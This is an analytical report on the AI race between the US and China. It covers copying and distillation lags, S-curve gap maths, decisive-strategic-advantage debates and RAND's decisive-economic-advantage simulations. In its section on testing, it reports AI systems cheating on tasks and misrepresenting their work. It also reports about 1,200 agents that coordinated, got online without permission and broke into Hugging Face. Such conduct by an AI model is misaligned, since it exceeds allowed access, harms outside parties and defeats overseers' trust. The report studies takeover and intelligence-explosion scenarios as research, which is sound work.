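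But copying takes time. A developer who understood a new method on the day it appeared might still need about three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research themselves.

The spread of talent, models and cheaper hardware helps leaders as well as followers. Researchers move in both directions between richer and poorer companies, and the richer ones can usually pay more. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, smaller companies can build on it without paying for the original training, but American companies can study it too. Cheaper hardware also benefits both sides, although in the scaling-law model of convergence it eventually helps the smaller developer more.

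Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one, is more one-sided. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, and Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

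How much ability a distilled model keeps depends on its size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on the science test GPQA. Models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but not a tenfold one.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind. If distillation reduced the rival's effective disadvantage to threefold, the lag would fall to five months. Epoch's average of seven months for China and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro lie between these figures, but some estimates are lower, such as Epoch's four months for open models. The calculated lags are only rough because they assume that past growth rates continue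 and that the follower gets new algorithms immediately.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than 6 to 7, if it could not follow American work. It lists several ways China draws on that work, including distillation, stolen secrets, smuggled chips, and training tasks and specialised datasets that Chinese companies can buy more cheaply after American companies have used them.

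Copying and distillation are much better for catching up than for overtaking. The closer a follower gets to the leader, the less it has left to learn from it. To get ahead, the follower must make its own discoveries, and more compute is a great advantage in making them. This is a reason to expect diffusion to leave followers persistently behind the leader instead of tied with it.

Distillation may also explain why followers are weaker in some fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest cyber tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. A model trained on the public versions' outputs might therefore have seen few examples of expert attacks.

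The lag may grow or shrink. The US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware reported in November that these measures might lengthen the lag to nine months. Leading companies may also extend it by using their own AI systems to speed up research. Over a longer period, China could reduce the compute gap by making more of its own chips. None of these changes would mean that anyone had moved closer to a capability ceiling or further from it.

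### What public scores leave out

Outsiders can usually test only the models that companies release. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable ones, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Suppose an American company finishes a model seven months before a Chinese rival finishes an equally good one. If the American company waits three months to release its model and the Chinese company releases immediately, the public lag will be four months. A longer American delay would make China appear to catch up even if the true lag had not changed. Chinese companies might also hold models back, and outsiders cannot tell from public data which side does so more.

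A model's score also doesn't measure how many copies its owner can run. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 succeeded completely in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about the same chance as one of those two models has in a single attempt. An attacker who can tolerate repeated failures could make up for a weaker model with more computing power, but one who must avoid detection might get only one attempt.

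The follower's model can be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one attempt with the American model would pay for about 70 with the Chinese one. But the number of attempts a whole country can make at once depends on how many chips it has, and the United States has far more.

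## Could a short lead be decisive before rivals catch up?

Even if rivals eventually become equal, one can be far ahead for a while. If AI progress became much faster, a lead of a few months could put one developer near the capability ceiling while another was still near the bottom. To gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), the leader would then have to use its better software to gain physical or political control before the other developer caught up. The best available estimate is that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough to sustain such an acceleration, but it seems to be getting closer.

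### How big can a temporary gap get?

Suppose that two developers follow the same S-curve, with growth rate k and ceiling K, and that the follower is T years behind. The gap is widest when the leader is as far above the halfway point as the follower is below it. At that moment it is

gap = K · tanh(kT/4)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large. The largest gap is therefore about kT/4 of the full range if progress is slow, and nearly the whole range if progress is fast. The table shows the results for a six-month lead.

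| Growth rate k (per year) | Early doubling time | Time to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Largest gap, as a share of the ceiling | Time for which the gap exceeds half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 4.4 years | 12% | None |
| 4 | 2 months | 13 months | 46% | None |
| 10 | 25 days | 5 months | 85% | 6 months |
| 20 | 13 days | 2.6 months | 99% | 6 months |

At k = 10, the gap stays above half the ceiling for almost exactly the length of the six-month lead, but the leader is above 90% while the follower is below 10% for only about three weeks. At k = 20, that second period lasts more than three months, and on steeper curves it approaches the full six months.

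The total advantage, meaning the gap added up over the whole climb, is K times T however fast progress is. Faster progress concentrates that total, replacing a small gap that lasts many years with a larger one that lasts about as long as the time lead.

The largest gap depends only on the product of the growth rate k and the lead T, so a shorter lead can offset faster growth. At k = 10, two companies one month apart would differ by at most 21% of the ceiling. With a seven-month lag, Epoch AI's average for China, the gap would peak at 90%. These figures assume that the follower's delay stays the same when progress speeds up, an assumption people have debated since at least 2019.

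### Would a thirty-year lead have been enough?

People who doubt that any single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) often cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has compared the coming change to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. They expect progress to be continuous and to spread among many projects as they trade and steal technology, so the leader will always have only slightly weaker rivals that can unite against it.

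Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's comparison but still put the chance that one project could take over the world at 30% or more. He imagined giving countries Elo ratings for their ability to wage war, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90% chance of winning a war against it. He thought the same had been true of other leading countries in the past 300 years, because weapons went out of date so quickly. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

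Kokotajlo reasoned that if a thirty-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, three years would be enough in a world moving 10 times faster, and 0.3 years, or less than four months, in one moving 100 times faster. He added that technology projects are often a year ahead of their nearest competitor. In his scenario, spying, sales and leaks cut such a lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At his speeds of 10 to 100 times, the correct figure is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would therefore equal thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

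A commenter objected that the Germany of 1939, if moved to 1910, would have collapsed because it depended on trade that did not yet exist. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used the industry there. The commenter answered that Germany lacked the fuel and munitions reserves to do so, and that the factories of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel to keep its army moving. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

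The same problem could affect an AI company whose software was effectively thirty years ahead. It would still have to use the chips, power stations and machine tools of its own time, most of which other companies make. If its software designed a better aircraft, for instance, the company might have to wait for somebody to produce the materials.

Another commenter argued that thirty years might be enough for a large country but not for a small project. A project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's wealth and people, yet ruled it three years later. But the Spanish had many local allies who wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and a leading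 AI developer might not find any.

### Hoarding, leaks and a mistake

To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo described a simple model in which every project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The leader has the most secrets, so it makes new discoveries slightly faster than anyone else and accumulates more secrets. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little when technology sped up, since people and institutions would work much as before. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its own atomic bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but he thought a whole economy's secrets were much harder to protect than one project's.

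Christiano replied that a company that keeps its technology secret falls behind, because rivals that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on more computers and on other companies' inventions. Kokotajlo thought investors might cover the cost of secrecy for several years. He also suggested that a government could tax a booming economy and put the money into a secret project. The two disagreed mostly about companies, and Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

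Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and found that he had made an important mistake by confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival finds 100 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas are a lead of only 0.3 years. The lead needed for a DSA also shrinks, from thirty years to three, so the leader still has only a tenth of what it needs, and the faster pace alone has not brought it any closer.

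His review compares the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents a race in which every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. If a strong wind provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the delay in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind represents public discoveries that every project can use.

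Public and private progress both raise k in the S-curve. Public progress also lowers T, so the largest gap may hardly change, but private progress leaves T alone, so the gap grows. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how much of the acceleration happens inside the leading project. If the leader stopped publishing papers and kept its best model for internal use, roughly as Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to do, copying and distillation would be much harder.

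He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough, and that leads of this length were common. But he gave up the idea that such a lead would easily survive several years of accelerating progress.

### What the leader must do before the follower arrives

To make a short lead decisive, a leader at the capability ceiling has to use its AI system to disable a rival's weapons, build better ones, or gain power over a government, because the system alone controls no territory or soldiers. Lasting economic dominance is a slower route. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. They add that even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised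 materials and regulation all take time.

Manufacturing is the most obvious delay. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and designs a weapon that takes eight months to manufacture. The follower needs eight months too, so the leader will be the only one with the weapon for six months. But the follower's AI will match the leader's two months before the first weapon is ready, and it can start at once on anything that needs no factory, such as looking for security holes in the weapon's control software. An attack made entirely with software avoids the manufacturing delay, since the leader could launch it at the start of its six-month lead.

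*Testing* takes time because the leader needs to know that both the weapon and the AI will work as intended. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In one incident this summer, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cyber tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. It would be very risky for a country to use such agents against a nuclear-armed rival after only a few days of checks, but every month of checking uses up a month of the lead.

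*Persuading people* is necessary if the leader is a company, or a faction within a government, that needs officials and soldiers to cooperate. AI might help with targeted persuasion of important decision-makers, as Chan and colleagues mention. They also point out that automating the work of the state would eventually reduce the number of people whose cooperation anyone needs. Kokotajlo imagined a corporation using AI-assisted lobbying and activism to take over the United States government, rather than fighting it. This would require no new weapons, but it would depend on the timing of elections, court cases and appointments.

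*Acting in secret* makes all of these slower. Large orders for equipment and electricity attract attention, and so do weapons tests. A leader that hides its plans also has to work with fewer people and suppliers. Working openly can be faster, but it gives rivals more warning.

With enough warning, a rival can respond long before its AI is as good as the leader's. It can disconnect important systems from the internet, disperse its weapons, steal the leader's model, ask its allies to withhold chips and materials, or threaten to attack while it still can. A nuclear-armed rival would keep its weapons unless the leader could find and disable nearly all of them, so it does not need to match the leader's AI to prevent its own defeat. These responses are easier than catching up, and they are perhaps the main reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive between great powers. The leader's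 best chance would be a sudden cyberattack that nobody had prepared for.

### Could AI research accelerate that much?

An early doubling time of 25 days, as in the k = 10 case, would probably require an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that this could happen through better software alone, without more chips. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, each improvement provides more and better AI researchers, who produce the next improvement. New ideas also get harder to find, but based on past research, Eth and Davidson think the feedback could outweigh this difficulty.

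Eth and Davidson discuss two possible obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. Training a system from scratch takes months, and testing new algorithms often takes a lot of computing power. Their summary of *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so both might keep getting faster.

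Chan and colleagues quantify such feedback using r, the return to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. With average values from these studies, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today's in about a year and a half.

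Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. At first, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as the rival's. Over the next 17 months, the leader doubles its software nine times and the rival about four and a half times, so the leader's ends up more than 50 times as good, although its lead is still six months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

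The evidence for r is weak, though. For two of the three research areas, the plausible range includes values below 1. The data also come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from bigger computers. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need more computing power as the largest models grow. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

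Ord shows that growth cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the time it takes one generation of AI to produce the next rapidly approaches zero. But a minimum generation time would not necessarily protect a follower. If each generation takes three months, a follower six months behind is two generations behind. The leader's AI then performs four times as well if each generation doubles performance, and a hundred times as well if each multiplies it by ten.

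In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) include the ceiling in their model. They assume that r falls with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. They place the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research, but admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. In their model, there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

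Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a developer six months ahead now has about 3 times as much as its rival. If progress were three times as fast, the same lead would give it about 30 times as much, and if progress were ten times as fast, about 100,000 times. But Davidson and Houlden got their results by assuming that the developer never pauses for people to understand what is happening, check that it is safe or assess legal risks. A leader that did pause would progress more slowly, and the gap would be smaller.

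### How close is self-sustaining acceleration?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt so far to measure the feedback. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the output of AI research, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

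The actual figure seems to be about 9% per point, compounded. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. At 9% per point, a 4.5-point gain would raise research output by a little under half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

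They also say the effect is probably increasing. A 9% average since early 2025 could reflect almost no effect at the start and a much larger one now. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the effect falls short of 15%, AI could not keep the acceleration going alone, but progress would not be slow, because companies are still adding researchers and chips.

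Any acceleration may also be narrow at first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Some of the gains would soon reach a limit. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. A leader might therefore be far ahead at finding software flaws but hardly ahead at running a supply chain. Its lead would then be more useful for launching a sudden cyber attack than for keeping whatever it gained.

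Forecasters have taken a large acceleration seriously without expecting it soon. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record in contests) gave 8%. Those forecasts came before most of the recent automation. According to Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026 with no more than broad human oversight, up from 1% in March. They believe that newer systems are approaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. However, the share of work that AI does is not a measure of research speed, and they do not offer a new estimate of the chance of a large acceleration.

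The companies hold most of the data needed for a better estimate, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. A rival that judged the leader only by its public models could lose part of its six months before realizing it had to respond.

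## Can one side still pull ahead if the systems are equally capable?

Two rivals with equally good AI can have very unequal amounts of it. A country with more chips, electricity and money can run more copies of the same system and use them in more factories, laboratories and offices. A capability ceiling doesn't limit the number of copies, so one side could still be far more powerful than the other. Whether its lead would keep growing is less certain, because in the most detailed model of this question, the largest gaps come from technology that never stops improving.

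### The same model on ten times as many chips

Suppose two states each have 10 million workers and run the same AI model. Each chip running the model does the work of one person. State A has 100 million chips and state B has 10 million. Counting people and AI together, A has the equivalent of 110 million workers and B has 20 million. A's tenfold advantage in chips therefore gives it 5.5 times as much labour as B.

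Workers also need capital, such as buildings and machines. If both states have the same amount, and it earns the usual 30% or so of income, A produces about 3.3 times as much as B. If investors then give A as much capital per worker as B has, the ratio rises to 5.5. The ratio gets closer to ten as both states add chips and their human workers matter less.

In some jobs, running more copies of an equally capable model works like a time lead. Suppose both states search the same 10,000 programs for security holes, and A finishes in one day while B takes ten. For nine days, A knows about flaws that B hasn't found yet, even though their models are equally good at finding them. Extra copies help much less when each step has to wait for the one before, as in a long experiment.

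Neither the United States nor China leads on every measure of quantity. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Measure | United States | China | Larger side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | US, 1.7 times |
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 4,670 TWh | 10,707 TWh | China, 2.3 times |
| Companies' AI spending in 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | US, 5 times |

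The American lead in AI computing power is larger than any of these, at roughly 16 times by 80,000 Hours' estimate. Data-centre capacity understates this lead, because China can build and power data centres faster than it can get advanced chips to fill them. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle, though the estimate dates from early 2025. The United States may instead run short of electricity. China is expected to add nearly six times as much generating capacity as the United States by 2030.

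### A model of how leads grow or fade

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models what happens to an early lead when each side can reinvest what it earns. It defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a situation in which economic feedback widens the lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The report does not settle whether economic dominance would bring military or political control.

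According to a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, large technological leads such as American dominance in semiconductors have always eroded. The model shows what would have to be true for AI to be an exception.

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a group of countries, and tracks three gaps between them:

- *Technology* (x) is how productive each side's AI and other methods are.
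- *Deployment* (z) is how much AI labour each side has added to its human workforce.
- *Hardware* (h) is how much AI each side's chips, data centres and power supply can run.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. Zero means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and doubling a gap squares the ratio. Each year the gaps change as follows:

change in x = φ + λ_x · x + β · min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ · x + λ_z · z − τ · max(0, z − h)

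change in h = ψ + μ · y + λ_h · h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. When λ is −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it, because the follower copies or catches up. A positive λ_x means better technology helps the leader improve its technology faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

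The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve the technology (β), but only if there is enough hardware to run it, so the formula uses the smaller of z and h. Better technology makes wider use worthwhile (ρ), a hardware shortage limits deployment (τ), and extra income pays for more hardware (μ). If investment adjusts quickly, the income gap, y, equals x + z when hardware is plentiful and x + h when it is short. If investment adjusts slowly, a growing technology lead takes longer to raise income.

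### Two ways to diverge without an intelligence explosion

A lead can grow in this model even if λ_x is negative, so that technology spreads to the follower. Suppose that hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of x adds ρ · x a year to the deployment gap, which also shrinks by a fraction |λ_z| of itself. It therefore settles at ρ · x / |λ_z|. That much extra deployment adds β · ρ · x / |λ_z| a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λ_x| · x. The lead grows if the addition is larger than the loss, or

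β · ρ > λ_x · λ_z

Sytsma calls this the *development flywheel*. If hardware is short, the leader can run only as much AI as its chips allow, and it has to buy more with its extra income. The lead then grows if

β · μ > λ_x · (λ_h + μ)

The left side is the strength of the loop in which income buys hardware, hardware generates experience, and experience improves technology. The right side is how strongly the technology and hardware gaps tend to close, after allowing for the hardware that the leader's existing hardware pays for. The table applies both conditions to three of the report's illustrative cases.

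| Case | β · ρ | λ_x · λ_z | Lead with plentiful hardware | β · μ | λ_x · (λ_h + μ) | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Fades | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Fades |

In the scaling-wall case, using AI does little to improve it and advantages disappear quickly, so the lead eventually halves about every four years. In the development-flywheel case, technology spreads almost as fast, but experience is worth far more. With plentiful hardware, the gap doubles about once a year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold and then sixteenfold. A hardware shortage slows the doubling to about every 4.5 years but does not stop it, because the leader can afford to expand faster.

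In the stable-gap case, the lead would grow if chips were unlimited, but it starts to shrink once deployment reaches the hardware limit. It takes roughly 30 years to halve, so the follower would hardly notice any progress.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters. Sytsma therefore drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, each time for 20 simulated years. The runs covered four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

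| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but less than hundredfold by year 20 | Hundredfold income gap by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |

The lead faded in 20 to 24% of runs in every setting. A longer head start had little effect on whether the lead grew, but it made extreme gaps more common. To go from equality to a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader's economy must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the runs where the lead grew more slowly, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average.

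Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware. Only two did so through the flywheel alone, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware. With self-reinforcing technology, the leader took about ten years on average to get a hundred times richer. The other routes usually took longer.

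These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ_x. The lead grows in the long run whenever λ_x is above zero. Sytsma drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which puts 62.5% of the draws above zero. A range from −0.30 to 0.10 would have put only 25% there.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation in which automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. The last figure is an assumption, and if a tenth survived, the limit would be about 0.2. The calculation also seems to give a fixed speed at which the leader pulls away, but in the model λ_x multiplies the existing gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens.

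About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λ_x. The lead faded in somewhat more than half of those, and only 82 (between 5 and 6%) reached a hundredfold gap. Nearly 80% of the runs with a positive λ_x reached that gap. The headline result therefore depends mostly on how often AI progress leads to further AI progress and how much of the benefit stays with the leader.

Technology also has no upper limit in the model. If λ_x is 0.3, a 10% lead in technology grows to a factor of more than 10^16 within 20 years, even without the other feedbacks. Sytsma acknowledges that the gap could settle at a very large but finite size if followers caught up faster when they were further behind.

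Another assumption is that AI can replace human workers completely. In an appendix to the report that relaxes this assumption, extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work. This weakens the feedback loops that depend on deployment, but they recover as AI takes over more of the economy.

### What can the follower do?

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. The *denial* strategy restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. *Containment* tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of runs in which each strategy prevented the hundredfold gap.

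| Strategy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still gained the follower an average of 6.9 years without self-reinforcing technology, but only 1.3 years with it. Denial also worked better when it began before the leader was five times richer. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial that began this early prevented the gap about a quarter of the time.

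The contrast follows largely from how the report represents the strategies. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, so a value of 0.3 becomes 0.24 and technology still reinforces itself. Without self-reinforcing technology, the same package weakens several links in a loop that may be barely strong enough to sustain itself. The percentages in the last column also come from only about 80 runs.

A follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not be able to carry out a denial strategy unless it controls something the leader cannot easily replace, as China does with critical minerals. JPMorganChase describes how China restricted mineral exports in 2025, which showed that it could threaten supplies for the whole AI industry.

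### What would a ceiling change?

A ceiling would remove the main cause of extreme gaps in these simulations. If both sides reach the same best possible technology, x is zero and cannot grow. Neither self-improvement nor experience can improve the technology further, so β is zero too. Both conditions for divergence without an intelligence explosion have β on the left side, so neither can hold.

The hardware and deployment gaps have no such limit, because a state can always build another data centre. With technology equal and hardware scarce, Sytsma's equations reduce to

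change in h = (μ + λ_h) · h

if investment adjusts quickly. The hardware lead keeps growing if the leader's extra income buys hardware faster than the follower catches up. Sytsma's ranges leave almost no room for that, since μ is at most 0.1 and λ_h is between about −0.37 and −0.1. With values from the middle of both ranges, the hardware gap halves in less than four years. With μ at 0.1 and λ_h at −0.11, it takes about 70 years, which for most political purposes is permanent.

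Those values of λ_h are based on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres, and they assume that the follower can get the equipment. Export controls prevent China from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, and JPMorganChase cites a forecast that no Chinese manufacturer will threaten the Dutch market leader, ASML, for at least ten years. If the follower cannot build what it needs, the hardware gap may last much longer than in the model.

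If the sides instead stop at slightly different technology levels, the lead is still limited. For example, if the leader's technology is permanently 10% better, with scarce hardware and the other values from the development-flywheel case, its income settles at about 21% above the follower's.

But technology could keep improving after AI capability reaches a ceiling. Sytsma's x covers all of a country's production methods, including factories and machines. If two states both had the best AI that anyone can build, but one ran ten times as many copies to design batteries or robots, that state might keep getting the better designs first. In that case, x would stop growing only when there was little left to invent or when the follower could copy inventions as fast as the leader made them.

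### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson considers how far a lead in quantity could go in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). For most of recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. Davidson thinks this could change when AI and robots can do all kinds of work. A country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger. The essay illustrates this with the formula

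Y(t) = Y_0 / (1 − k · Y_0 · t)

where Y_0 is the starting output and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Take k as 0.001 and give two countries starting outputs of 60 and 40. The larger one begins by growing at 6% a year and the smaller at 4%.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
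| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Both countries have equally good AI in this example, and the larger one pulls away only because it started with more. The formula gives infinite output shortly after the last row, so it can describe only a period of acceleration before physical limits slow growth.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull ahead, because countries that trade with one another grow as one economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, and the rest of the world could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks the United States could get there alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the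 United States about 70%.

No country makes everything it needs, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reinvent the chipmaking machines it now gets from ASML. Davidson thinks a leader whose economy was doubling every few weeks or months might accept even a threefold fall in output, since output would soon recover. The leader could also reduce trade gradually.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might, for example, teach workers in Germany to build advanced robots in their existing factories. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. To stop this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading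 country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of the United States and its allies is most likely to try, by extending its controls on chips.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to fall sharply once AI systems do all the research. No human employee would know the important secrets, and a foreign government could not plant a human spy among AI researchers in a data centre. The reader thought even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow everyone else if other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade. But the argument about leaks applies only to research secrets, and a buyer could still take apart a robot and copy it.

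In Davidson's example, a country with 90% of world output eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up. It could make its lead permanent by taking unclaimed resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that took 90% of the solar system's resources would still have them after everyone else had equally good technology. It is unclear whether a country could take a share of these resources much larger than its share of world output, especially if others saw what was happening.

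A single company would find it much harder to pull ahead. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and a temporary monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson first expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, but he later found much faster growth more plausible after explosive progress in AI software.

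### Betting on deployment

If rivals have equally good models, they have to compete on price, availability and how well people use them. According to JPMorganChase, China has already chosen to compete mainly this way. The United States is spending heavily on the most capable models, while Chinese policy pushes industries to adopt AI widely, and Chinese developers offer cheap models that are good enough for most customers. A model that is 90% as capable but costs far less to run can reach many more companies and governments. By one estimate, global downloads of Chinese and American models reached parity in 2025.

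JPMorganChase argues that benchmark scores exaggerate the practical difference between American and Chinese models. This argument is more convincing for routine office work than for difficult tasks such as cyber attacks, where CAISI found large gaps in its tests. A ceiling would strengthen China's position, because American developers would gain less and less from extra spending on the frontier, while China could keep adding users. China also has cheaper electricity, averaging $0.08 per kilowatt-hour against $0.18 in the United States.

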